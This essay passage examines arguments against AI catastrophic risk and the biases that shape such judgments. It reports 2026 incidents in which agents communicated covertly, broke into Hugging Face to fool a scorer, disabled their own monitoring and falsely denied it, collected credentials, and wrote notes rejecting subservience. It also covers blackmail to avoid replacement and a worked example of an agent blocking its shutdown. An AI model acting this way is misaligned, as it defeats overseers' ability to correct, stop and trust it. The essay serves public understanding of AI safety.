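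LeCun doubts that people would lose control of such machines. Many who share his doubt see AI as a tool. In Field's survey, a little over a third of the experts accepted each of this view's main claims, that AI will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch it off. Several arguments lead to this view, and some are much better than others. Two misunderstandings can also make the danger look absurd before anyone considers the arguments.

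### Taking the warning to be about chatbots

People who think of ChatGPT when they hear that AI might kill everyone will reasonably find the idea silly, because ChatGPT answers a question and then does nothing until someone asks another.

In a short FAQ, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes contrasts today's chatbots with a future AI that someone could give seed money and tell to found a company. It would do this as well as the most competent human chief executive working only remotely. People could run millions of copies at once, for perhaps ten cents an hour each, or $876 a year for a copy that runs continuously. Byrnes says that ChatGPT is not this kind of AI, that no such AI exists yet, and that he is making no claim about when it will arrive. To readers who doubt that anyone would want such an AI, he points out that many companies are already trying to build it.

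Somebody who says "my chatbot can't even plan a holiday" is right about the chatbot but hasn't answered the warning, which is about future systems. The people giving the warning are partly to blame for the confusion, since they often use the misbehaviour of current systems as evidence about future ones. The distinction Byrnes drew between the two has also become less clear since then. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated in September 2026, its agents worked for 10 to 34 hours at a stretch with no person involved, though they still could not have run a company.

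### Taking it to be about a machine that hates us

In films, the machine usually becomes conscious, resents its makers and turns on them. A more thoughtful version of this idea is that a machine would need to be conscious before it could care about surviving. One commenter on the summary *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* agreed with LeCun that intelligence contains no desire for self-preservation or dominance, but wondered whether very intelligent systems might become conscious and get those desires that way. The idea is natural because the only beings we know of that plan to stay alive are conscious.

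An AI could act to avoid being switched off without being conscious or hating anyone. Suppose a museum gives an AI agent 10,000 old letters to transcribe over a weekend, and the agent picks the plan that it expects will complete the most letters. There is a 30% chance that a technician will shut the computers down for maintenance halfway through, which would leave 5,000 letters undone. If the agent simply starts work, it can expect to finish 8,500 letters on average (0.7 × 10,000 + 0.3 × 5,000). If it first makes sure that the shutdown can't affect it, which takes as long as transcribing 100 letters, it can expect to finish 9,900, so it chooses this second plan.

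The agent has no grudge against the technician, who figures in that calculation only as a 30% chance of losing 5,000 letters. The second plan would still score higher if the museum replaced the letters with tax returns or X-rays, which makes this a very small example of instrumental convergence.

This example doesn't show how AI could end the world, because the agent has a reason to avoid interruption until Monday but no reason to take over anything. A professional forecaster of asset prices, who read the literature on AI risk as an outsider in 2023, similarly objected that a system might fulfil its goal and then stop. That seems right for jobs with an end. But companies also want AI for open-ended jobs, such as increasing profits, where more money and computers will nearly always help.

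The other gap is that a language model does not rank plans by a single number. Training it to finish long jobs may or may not make it behave as if it did, and much of the serious disagreement is about whether it will.

### Software does only what it is told

A computer carries out its instructions exactly, so when an ordinary program causes damage, somebody either wrote bad code or gave it a bad instruction. If AI is the same, every AI disaster will be a human mistake, and the remedy is the care that engineers already take with software in aircraft and hospitals. Even the break-ins of 2026 seem to fit this view, since the agents responsible were taking hacking tests at the time.

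The program that runs a neural network does the arithmetic just as its programmers wrote it. But nobody wrote the billions of numbers that go into the arithmetic, and those determine what the model does with a request. The requests are also in English, which leaves gaps that a programming language wouldn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that staff had told to post its results only on the company's internal chat. It was working on a public benchmark whose instructions told participants to post their results on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, so in a sense it did do what it was told, but it spent an hour getting past the restrictions that should have stopped it. Earlier models had given up when they were blocked.

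Two incidents from October are harder to put down to a contradiction, because no sensible employee would have read the agents' orders as a reason to disable monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), a user had told one agent not to send messages during a search of the company's chat history. Later, while working on a repair, the agent turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team because of this instruction. A second agent, which was moving a program from one place to another, removed the program's safety monitoring to match a reference version, then told the user that it hadn't.

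Clearer instructions do help. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company shared a name with the fictional target of an exercise. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. A defender of the tool view can fairly call this debugging. But getting the instructions and the training right, so that the system does what people mean, is the alignment problem. Someone who says that AI only does what it is told still has to show that people can solve that problem in time.

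### We can switch it off

AI runs on computers that people own, in data centers that need enormous amounts of electricity. No AI system can yet make its own chips or keep a power station running. If a system misbehaves, its owners can stop it without first understanding it.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 mostly supports this belief. Once OpenAI realized something was badly wrong, it stopped the test runs and quarantined the model mainly responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains no sign that the agents prevented either step.

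But the same account shows how long it took OpenAI to begin the shutdown. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving each other messages on 12 May. In late May, a team inside OpenAI noticed some of the messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security staff who handled it did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The staff rebuilt the affected system, but the agents soon had a new message board, and over the following days they broke into Hugging Face. On 19 July, about seven weeks after OpenAI's staff first saw something odd, an alert led the company to start stopping the runs.

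So the off switch worked, but only after someone knew to press it. The main reply to the objection is that people will leave a system on if they haven't noticed it misbehaving or have come to depend on it. A company could decide this afternoon to shut down an agent that answers its emails. Given only an ambiguous warning, it would think much harder before shutting down the agents that do most of its work.

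Building an AI that doesn't mind being switched off is also harder than it sounds. The museum could penalise its agent 2,000 letters for interfering with a shutdown. If the museum always caught it, interfering would be worth 7,900 letters and the agent would leave the technician alone. If the museum caught it only half the time, the average penalty would be 1,000 letters, interfering would be worth 8,900, and the agent would interfere again. A bigger penalty would fix this case, but it would also make the agent more careful to avoid getting caught, and the museum would still have to list in advance everything that counts as interfering.

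People still disagree about whether our ability to notice trouble will keep up with AI. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. When Anthropic tested several new monitors on its own incidents, most did well, but one type would have missed the incident that worried the company most. People who say "just turn it off" are right about the systems of 2026, provided somebody is watching, but the warning is about later systems that might be good at avoiding notice.

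### Intelligence brings no desires

LeCun attributes the wish for power to evolution. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) argues that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. He has since added that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves live in hierarchies and have a drive to dominate, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, do not. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* summarises his point that the smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. Politicians often have staff who are cleverer than they are, and most of those staff have no wish to take over. LeCun proposes that we design AI to be like them.

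Much of LeCun's argument is hard to dispute. He is right to object when people picture a superintelligent machine as a sort of Napoleon, because they are giving it a primate's motives. People who argue that AI is dangerous agree with him that intelligence comes with no particular desires, which is close to the orthogonality thesis.

The two sides disagree about what happens once the machine has a task. LeCun's ideal staff member may have no ambition, but if her boss tells her to get a difficult bill through parliament, she will want access to people, a budget and job security until the vote, because these will help her pass it. She won't bribe anyone because she also cares about the law, other people and her own future, and evolution and upbringing gave her most of those concerns. A machine that never evolved lacks the instinct for fair play as well as the instinct to dominate.

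Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun favours systems with explicit objectives and built-in guardrails, and that he compares the problem to aircraft safety, arguing that proper engineering makes the chance of major harm extremely small. According to Belshaw, LeCun also thinks AI could be given a "moral character". Belshaw finds this laughable, because people have so easily got language models to break their safety rules. That may be a little unfair to LeCun, who considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence and wants to build something else, so their failures are not failures of his design. But nobody has yet built his design at anything like the scale where it would need to work.

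The comparison with aircraft also supports people who fear AGI. Flying became safe over a century in which aeroplanes crashed, investigators found out why, and manufacturers changed the next model. LeCun expects AI to become safer in the same way. People who fear AGI think an early failure might leave no chance to fix the next model. This seems to be the real disagreement, and the comparison with chimpanzees has little to do with it.

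### A truly intelligent system would be wise or kind

Some people find it hard to believe that an AI could be intelligent enough to outwit humanity yet stupid enough to destroy it to make paper clips. The strongest version of this objection is that if some things really are morally wrong, a mind much better than ours at finding the truth should recognize that too, perhaps more clearly than we do.

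The usual reply is that a machine could know what is right without caring about it, as a con artist does. Philosophers have long argued, without settling the question, about whether anyone can fully understand that an act is wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it. It would be rash to rely on the reassuring answer, that such understanding always motivates, but nobody has disproved it.

Language models have given the objection a newer and more practical form. Bostrom's paper-clip machine began with a blank mind and a single goal, whereas a language model is trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including most of what people have ever published about kindness and fairness. It would be odd if a model learned to predict that writing well without picking up any of the values in it. The systems we are actually building may therefore start out much closer to us than the ones in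 the old thought experiments.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident offers some evidence for this. Some agents came across the message board, saw what the others were doing and left. One of them reasoned that their activity was "clearly unethical" and concluded "We won't." When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and invited objections on ethical grounds, another told it not to. Nobody had given these agents instructions for that situation, so their scruples presumably came from training, and human writing is a likely source.

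The same account contains an agent that recognised it should not harm real systems, paused, and then carried on when another agent wrote "GO" and set a deadline of six minutes. Anthropic reports something similar about its model Claude Fable 5, which had described price-fixing as unethical and then talked itself into doing it in a simulated business. Both models had the right view of the matter, and it gave way under mild pressure. (People do this as well, which is part of the worry about copying them.)

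AI models may also learn to resist being replaced from what people have written about evil AI. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where it learned that someone planned to replace it. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and other misconduct appeared in as many as 96% of tested scenarios, and that other developers' models behaved in similar ways. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later concluded the behaviour came originally from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

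Anthropic says it has removed this behaviour from its newer models, which suggests that bad behaviour learned from human writing can be trained away. A 2026 follow-up on Anthropic's alignment blog confirms substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but also describes new cases in which models altered records or hid code changes, in some cases to protect another model. The idea that AI absorbs human values therefore looks at least half right, but it leaves open which humans' values AI absorbs and whether those values will hold when a task gets difficult.

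### A program without a body can do little

The financial forecaster who thought an AI might be content also had a good argument about the limits of thinking. Suppose a cure for cancer lies in the unanalysed venom of a rare Alaskan toad. A superintelligence could read every paper ever written on cancer and still not find the cure, because the missing fact isn't in the papers. Somebody has to find the toad and run the trials. If most of the world is like this, an AI in a data centre can't conquer it by thinking hard, and stories in which it quickly invents some irresistible technology are closer to magic than to science.

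This is a strong objection to those stories, but a weaker reason to think a program can't do harm, because so much of ordinary life already runs through computers. A remote employee can move money, hire people, sign contracts and give orders using only a keyboard. AI agents did some of this clumsily in 2026. One Anthropic model went looking for cryptocurrency to pay for something it needed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. Some of the affected sites were run by American government agencies, though the company says the practical impact was minimal. According to Scientific American, agents sent malicious files to real people in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

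An AI that can do damage is still a long way from managing without people, which was Cotra's point about power stations and chips. The toad argument applies fully here, because factories and robots take time and trial and error to build, even if a genius designs them. People disagree about how much time this would take, and about whether humans would build most of the robots anyway for their own reasons.

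### What the incidents of 2026 show

The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic refute one popular version of the tool view, that AI only does what somebody asks it to do. It is much less clear that they show AI has a drive for power.

The Hugging Face incident was the largest. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), by one of the outside investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately found ways to communicate, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents had already worked out how to get the answers to their test, which Cotra had assumed they were trying to steal. They believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool it. OpenAI adds that its scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing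 from the attack.

That effort is alarming, but it all started from a test score. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the same pattern, with agents behaving worst when they had plenty of time and a task that might be impossible. OpenAI had also turned off many of its usual safeguards for the test. In the setup ordinary ChatGPT users get, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

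Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which its models got into real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it to them. Anthropic blames recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, meaning that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. One model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, although it usually carried on when Anthropic re-ran the episode. Another tried to abandon its task, which suggests that it had no strong drive to keep running, and broke into other people's systems only after finding that it couldn't quit.

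The explanation that an agent "was only trying to finish the task" should not be too comforting, because that is what the argument for danger predicts. The museum's agent, for example, was only trying to finish the letters. The argument also predicts that an agent will gather lasting resources or resist being shut down because doing so would help with almost any goal, but these cases don't show that behavior.

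A few details do point that way. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group, which they sometimes called a "swarm". Cotra found agents that risked failing their own tests to help the others, which is hard to explain as mere eagerness to pass. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an unreleased version of Astra that left notes for its future self on 27 occasions during training. One told it to "feel no obligation to be subservient". OpenAI's researchers called this relatively rare but a cause for concern. Writing such a note is different from acting on it, and a model trained on many stories about rebellious robots could write one without any plan behind it. But "it was just finishing the task" doesn't explain the notes,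 and OpenAI admits that it has no "satisfying explanation" for the two agents that weakened their own monitoring in October.

Cotra thinks the Hugging Face attack was more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects agents will soon be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and thinks the company could then lose control as it hands over more of its work to them. A reader replied that "rogue" might be the wrong word, since the system could simply be trying very hard to complete its task, and using secrecy and teamwork because they help.

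More incidents should help to distinguish between these readings. If impossible tasks are the main cause, rewarding models for stopping and saying that a task is impossible, as OpenAI has begun to do, should get rid of most of the behaviour. The British tests give some reason to doubt this, because in some of the runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 runs. Scientific American notes that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped from anything.

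## How people think about unprecedented catastrophes

A person can expect AGI within ten years and accept that it might escape human control, yet give it little thought. Several writers attribute this to how people think about disasters that have never happened. The best known, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has warned for some twenty years that AI could kill everyone. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), he argued that about a dozen errors psychologists had found in experiments also distort how people think about human extinction. Davies and Roy-Stang applied a longer list of such errors to AI in a 2025 review, *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*.

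Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works on extinction risk, wrote a shorter list in 2018 for a paper on research priorities. He picked effects that had held up when other laboratories repeated the experiments, because many famous psychology experiments had recently failed that test. A prospective co-author asked him to cut the list, fearing that academic AI researchers wouldn't know enough cognitive science to follow it. Critch did so, but the co-author still dropped out of the paper.

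Igor Ivanov uses short stories to illustrate five reasons why people dismiss the danger of AI. One is about a scientist who has coped with stress since childhood by denying its cause, and another is about a podcast host who can't picture how AI would do the damage. The other three concern careers, social pressure and dislike of activists. Ivanov made the characters up, so the stories are not evidence for his reasons. He also says there are rational arguments against the risk.

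Most of these writers already think the danger is real, so they have a motive to find faults in the thinking of people who disagree. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, supports Yudkowsky's work. Yudkowsky himself warns that people who learn about biases can end up finding one in every argument they dislike.

### Expecting the harm to fall on others

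In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 students to compare their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to own a home and less likely to develop a drinking problem. Some of them must have been wrong, because the average student's chances can't be better than average. This tendency is called optimism bias. Critch cites two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, as evidence for it.

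People's answers about AI show a similar gap. *Substance or Spectacle?*, an analysis of Pew data, reports that nearly three in four American workers were concerned about AI's effect on workers generally, but only one in three were concerned for themselves. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* reports that Poles also expected AI to harm other people more than themselves or those close to them, and saw greater risk for more distant groups.

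Some of this may be accurate. If AI threatens a third of jobs, most workers can reasonably worry about workers in general while only a third worry about their own jobs. A plumber who thinks translators have more to fear is probably right. Showing a bias would require comparing each person's worry with the real risk to their job, which nobody knows.

Optimism bias also does not easily explain indifference to extinction, because it concerns how people rate themselves against others, and extinction would kill everyone. Critch avoids this problem by applying the bias to developers, who might think their own system safer than a rival's. And people do not seem especially optimistic about humanity's chances. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys in which the median American put the chance of human extinction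 this century at 5%, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15%. A group of 80 specialists in extinction risk had given a median of 6%.

### Feeling in control

The illusion of control better fits the belief that people can always switch AI off. In 1975 Ellen Langer sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers, some of whom chose their ticket while others were handed one. When she later asked how much they would sell their tickets for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. According to Critch, a 1996 meta-analysis covered 53 experiments on the illusion.

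The danger in the argument about AGI is losing control of it, so Critch calls the illusion of control "extremely pertinent". Davies and Roy-Stang add that stress and competition seem to make the illusion worse, which would matter in companies racing to release a product. Unlike lottery players, who can't influence the draw, engineers have a good deal of influence over the systems they build, but they may overestimate it. OpenAI's seven-week delay in stopping its agents in 2026 might reflect the illusion, or its staff might just have been busy.

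Davies and Roy-Stang describe an experiment that would help, though they did not run it. People would do a task with several AI systems that follow different shares of their instructions (100%, 90%, 80% and so on), then rate how much control they had over each system.

### Eight billion deaths and one oily bird

Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The groups were told that the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year, and Yudkowsky recounts that their average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively. The usual explanation for this scope insensitivity is that people picture one bird soaked in oil and decide how much they would pay based on that picture. Other studies found much the same with lakes, wilderness areas and even human deaths. When researchers multiplied the stated risk of death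 from drinking water by about 600, people offered only four times as much to deal with it.

PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, the campaign group's account of why its message fails, argues that hardly anyone feels a 1% chance of extinction, or eight billion deaths, to be as bad as 80 million certain deaths, even if it is.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested how people judge human extinction. It used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Parfit thought the second difference was greater, because survivors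 could rebuild, while extinction would end humanity's whole future. He expected most people to disagree.

They did. The table gives the percentage who agreed with Parfit that the step from 80% to 100% is the greater one.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
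| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Plain wording plus a reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Humanity, if it survives, goes on to a far better world | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The pattern was largely the same across countries, although in America the sterility version didn't differ reliably from the plain one. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect the long term. The effect of the reminder supports the claim about the long term, since simply telling people that humanity could recover from one catastrophe but not the other more than doubled the British figure.

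If only people now alive count, the majority were right to judge the step from no deaths to 80% of humanity dying as worse than the step from 80% to everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first step kills 6.4 billion and the second kills another 1.6 billion. Whether people who will never be born should also count is a moral question, and philosophers disagree about it. The result explains little about indifference to the danger from AI, because someone who thinks that killing 80% of humanity is nearly as bad as extinction has strong reason to prevent both.

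When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about human extinction by itself, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another American sample, asked to rank reducing that risk against seven ordinary issues, placed it sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said the chance of extinction this century would have to reach 30% before reducing it deserved first place, which is six times the median estimate of the actual chance.

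If people give human extinction low priority because they are insensitive to scale, making the scale obvious should raise its priority. Coleman and colleagues had half of 1,000 participants first consider a threat to a city of a million people. Those participants required a much lower chance of extinction before making it the top priority (a median of 9.5%, against 20% for the others), but they didn't give it noticeably more weight against healthcare or education. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change people's priorities either, though it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%.

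So people may have fairly fixed priorities, or they may think money spent on hospitals is more certain to do some good. The surveys date from 2022 to 2024 and mention AI only as one of several possible causes, so people might answer differently if asked now about AI alone.

### Judging by what comes to mind

In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether more English words begin with R or have R as their third letter. Most wrongly said that more begin with R. Words beginning with R are easier to think of, and people seemed to use that ease to judge how common the words were, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. The letter experiment itself is a bit shaky, since researchers who later tested a wider set of letters in German didn't find the same bias.

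Yudkowsky describes a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought murder was a more common cause of death than diabetes. A follow-up study counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors correlated closely with what the papers printed (0.85 and 0.89).

Nobody can remember an extinction, so Yudkowsky infers that people will tend to underestimate the chance of one. Ivanov's podcast host has the same trouble, and keeps asking for a concrete account of how AI would cause one but gets abstract principles in reply. Trippenbach and colleagues give some evidence that concrete cases hold people's attention better. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through years of public warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, after the press reported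 suicides linked to chatbots. But searches measure interest, not belief, and parents had good reason to be interested in those stories whether or not they misjudged how common such deaths were.

Picturing the danger vividly can also make it look silly. One reader told Ivanov that he found the arguments for AI doom fairly convincing and had no good answer to them, but that the conclusion kept bringing obviously fictional scenes to mind. He suspected this was worse than having no picture.

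### Expecting life to go on as normal

Normalcy bias is the tendency to expect that things will carry on as usual despite signs that they won't. The idea comes largely from studies of disasters, and no single experiment established it. In 1962 Robert Kates found that people on flood plains were "prisoners of their experience" and took the worst flood they remembered as the worst they needed to worry about. Later researchers reported that dams make floods rarer but also make people careless, so average yearly damage goes up. If people treat small AI accidents in the same way, they could conclude from the break-ins of 2026 that AI poses no danger much worse than a break-in.

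PauseAI says that about 80% of people show normalcy bias in disasters, and that survivors of the September 11 attacks waited six minutes on average before leaving the towers. The wait is a weak example of this bias because many people in the buildings didn't know what had happened, and it isn't obviously irrational to look for information before walking down sixty flights of stairs.

Bibb Latané and John Darley came closest to a laboratory test in an experiment published in 1969, in which smoke entered a room where people were waiting. When people waited alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three ordinary participants waited together, someone reported it in only 38% of groups. When a participant waited with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% reported it. A 2011 meta-analysis confirmed that people are slower to act in groups, though the effect is smaller when the emergency is plainly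 dangerous.

Yudkowsky thinks this helps to explain why people ask, "If the risk is real, why isn't anyone doing something about it?" They judge the danger by how others react, while the others are doing the same. This explanation was better in 2008 than it is now, because by October 2026 the chief executive of a leading AI company had publicly called for a slowdown and several polls had reported that most Americans were worried.

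In the most direct test with AI, which concerned jobs, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people different forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the earlier dates made people only slightly more worried and didn't significantly change their views on government safety nets. Normalcy bias would produce this result, but so would simple disbelief among people who had heard many technology forecasts before.

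### Avoiding thoughts of death

Some people argue that the public turns away from warnings about extinction because the warnings remind them of death. The idea comes from terror management theory, the claim that people reminded of their own death cling more tightly to their beliefs and self-esteem. In a well-known test from 1989, 22 municipal judges set bail in an imaginary prostitution case. The half who had first written about their own death set an average bail of $455, while the others set an average of $50.

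This effect has the worst replication record of any in this section. Many Labs 4, a project published in 2022, repeated a related experiment with more than 2,000 people at 21 laboratories. It found almost no effect, even in laboratories that the original researchers had advised. One failure doesn't refute a theory with hundreds of studies behind it, but it is a good reason not to treat the theory as settled.

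Trippenbach and colleagues, who want to mobilise the public for AI regulation, treat the role of fear of death as settled. They tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. That is useful for campaigners, but the test doesn't isolate fear of death as the cause. Job losses are also closer, easier to picture and more widely believed in than extinction, and any of these differences could explain the result.

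The theory doesn't obviously predict disbelief. The judges became harsher towards someone who had broken the rules, but they didn't deny that they would die.

Yudkowsky observed that people who would never hurt a child sometimes respond to the idea of extinction by saying that maybe humanity doesn't deserve to survive, as if they were discussing the ending of a film. He admitted that his evidence was only anecdotal. Coleman and colleagues have since roughly estimated how common such views are. In their American samples, about 7% said extinction within a hundred years would be good, and around a quarter said it would be neither good nor bad.

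### Growing used to it

In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words, made-up characters resembling Chinese, and photographs of strangers' faces, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. The more often people had seen something, the more they liked it. Psychologists call this the mere-exposure effect, and Critch cites a meta-analysis of 208 experiments that found it "robust and reliable". He worries that developers who spend months with a system will come to think it is safe because they are used to it.

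However, people can like something they know is dangerous, such as riding a motorcycle. Meier et al. (2026) provide some evidence for Critch's idea. They interviewed 13 people and linked passive acceptance to the normalisation of AI's risks and emotional distance from them, though they call their results preliminary.

However, a larger body of data suggests that familiarity with AI doesn't make people less worried about it. *Substance or Spectacle?* found that heavy users of AI were no less concerned than light users about workers in general, and noticeably more likely to be concerned for themselves. Gallup found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026, which gives no sign that familiarity is winning them over. But neither source followed developers, who know their systems much better than ordinary users do.

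### How the same habits can inflate the fear

If availability makes people underrate disasters they can't remember, it should also make them overrate disasters they have seen in films. Yudkowsky complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films almost as if they were historical cases, and calls this generalising from fictional evidence. Davies and Roy-Stang add that people tend to believe what they hear repeatedly, so repeated headlines about doom could persuade them without any new evidence. Repeated advertising could likewise persuade them that a company's products are safe.

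A detailed story can also seem more likely than a vague one. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked 88 students to rank eight statements about her by probability. Most of the students (89%) thought Linda was likelier to be a feminist activist who worked as a bank teller than to be a bank teller at all. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. According to Davies and Roy-Stang, a later replication found a lower error rate of 58%, which fell to 33% when participants had a small incentive to answer correctly.

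Suppose somebody thinks there is a 4% chance that AI will kill at least a million people by 2050. They read a story in which an AI escapes from its developer, poses as a scientist by email and hires a laboratory to make a virus that kills millions. Say a quarter of all such disasters would involve a virus, in half of those the AI would hire a laboratory this way, and in a fifth of those it would have escaped from its developer first. The chance of the whole story is then 0.04 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1%, a fortieth of the original 4%. A reader who finds the story gripping and puts its chance at 10% has committed the conjunction fallacy. The story might reasonably lead them to raise the 4% if it shows them a danger they hadn't thought of, but it can never be more probable than the general disaster.

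Reassuring stories work the same way. Someone might say that AI will be safe because the company will test it, the government will inspect it, monitors will catch any misbehaviour and the off switch will work. If safety depends on all four and each has an independent 90% chance of working, the chance that they all work is only about 66% (0.9⁴). If any one of them would be enough, the chance that all four fail is one in 10,000. Two people who disagree about AI could both find these safeguards plausible and differ only on whether all four are needed or any one is enough.

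People also tend to overestimate the chance that several events will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. In a 1973 experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, participants could bet on drawing a red marble seven times out of seven from a bag in which 90% were red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag in which 10% were. They preferred the first bet, which has a 48% chance of winning, to the second, which has a 52% chance. Davies and Roy-Stang think loss of control over AI could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely, and infer that people will underestimate the danger. But the same finding suggests that people will overestimate the probability that an argument is right when it depends on five steps all being true, as the usual argument for danger does.

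The way a pollster asks for a number may also inflate the answer, as the experiment with the odds of death by lightning suggested. AI Impacts replies that its four wordings gave similar results among AI researchers, but all four asked for percentages, so the similar results can't show whether asking for percentages raises the answers.

People's feelings about AI in general may matter more than any of this. In experiments by Melissa Finucane and colleagues in 2000, telling people that a technology such as nuclear power had large benefits made them think it less risky, and telling them that it was risky made them think it less useful, although the information about one implied nothing about the other. Similarly, Yudkowsky admits that when he began thinking about future technologies, he expected the largest benefits from AI and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. Today the effect could well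 make people more worried, since someone who resents AI for taking jobs or filling the internet with rubbish may find it easier to believe that it will kill everybody.

### What anyone has shown about AI

Of these effects, only the optimism gap has clear direct evidence concerning AI, and that evidence is about jobs and everyday harms. The study of job forecasts fits normalcy bias but has other explanations, and the message test does not show that people were avoiding thoughts of death. Researchers have studied how people judge the scale of extinction, but not extinction by AI in particular. The illusion of control, the conjunction fallacy and the influence of films are well supported or at least plausible in general, but the case for applying them to AI relies on studies of lotteries, the bank-teller problem and newspaper reports of deaths. The claim that familiarity dulls worry also relies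 on evidence from outside AI, and the figures on AI users count somewhat against it.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that there was no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risk, and that there should be. Some of the missing experiments would cost little to run. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest asking one group how likely it is that somebody will create AGI this century and another how likely it is that Meta will. If the group asked about Meta gave the higher number, that would show that the conjunction fallacy affects judgments about AI.

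## Careers, distrust and political loyalty

Yoshua Bengio had encountered the argument that AI could escape human control by 2019, when he reviewed a draft of Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. He understood the argument but continued his research, and he did not become seriously worried until 2023. He had more at stake than the volunteers in psychology experiments, because accepting the argument meant doubting his life's work. Company executives also have interests that affect how they talk about the danger, and the parties that voters support have begun to take sides on it.

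### Why Bengio and Hinton took so long

Bengio writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had reasons not to worry in 2019. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and he expected it to work so differently from existing systems that nobody could yet design safety measures for it. But he admits that he was also "looking the other way". He had been a researcher since 1986 and thought his work was good for the world, so it was painful to consider that it might not be. He told TIME it was like learning that you had been "actually building a bomb".

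When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its abilities than reassured by its flaws. He had thought AI would need some new method before it could reason, yet GPT-4 seemed to have improved mostly through more computing power and training. He had also spent over two years working on a method that might supply whatever was still missing. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

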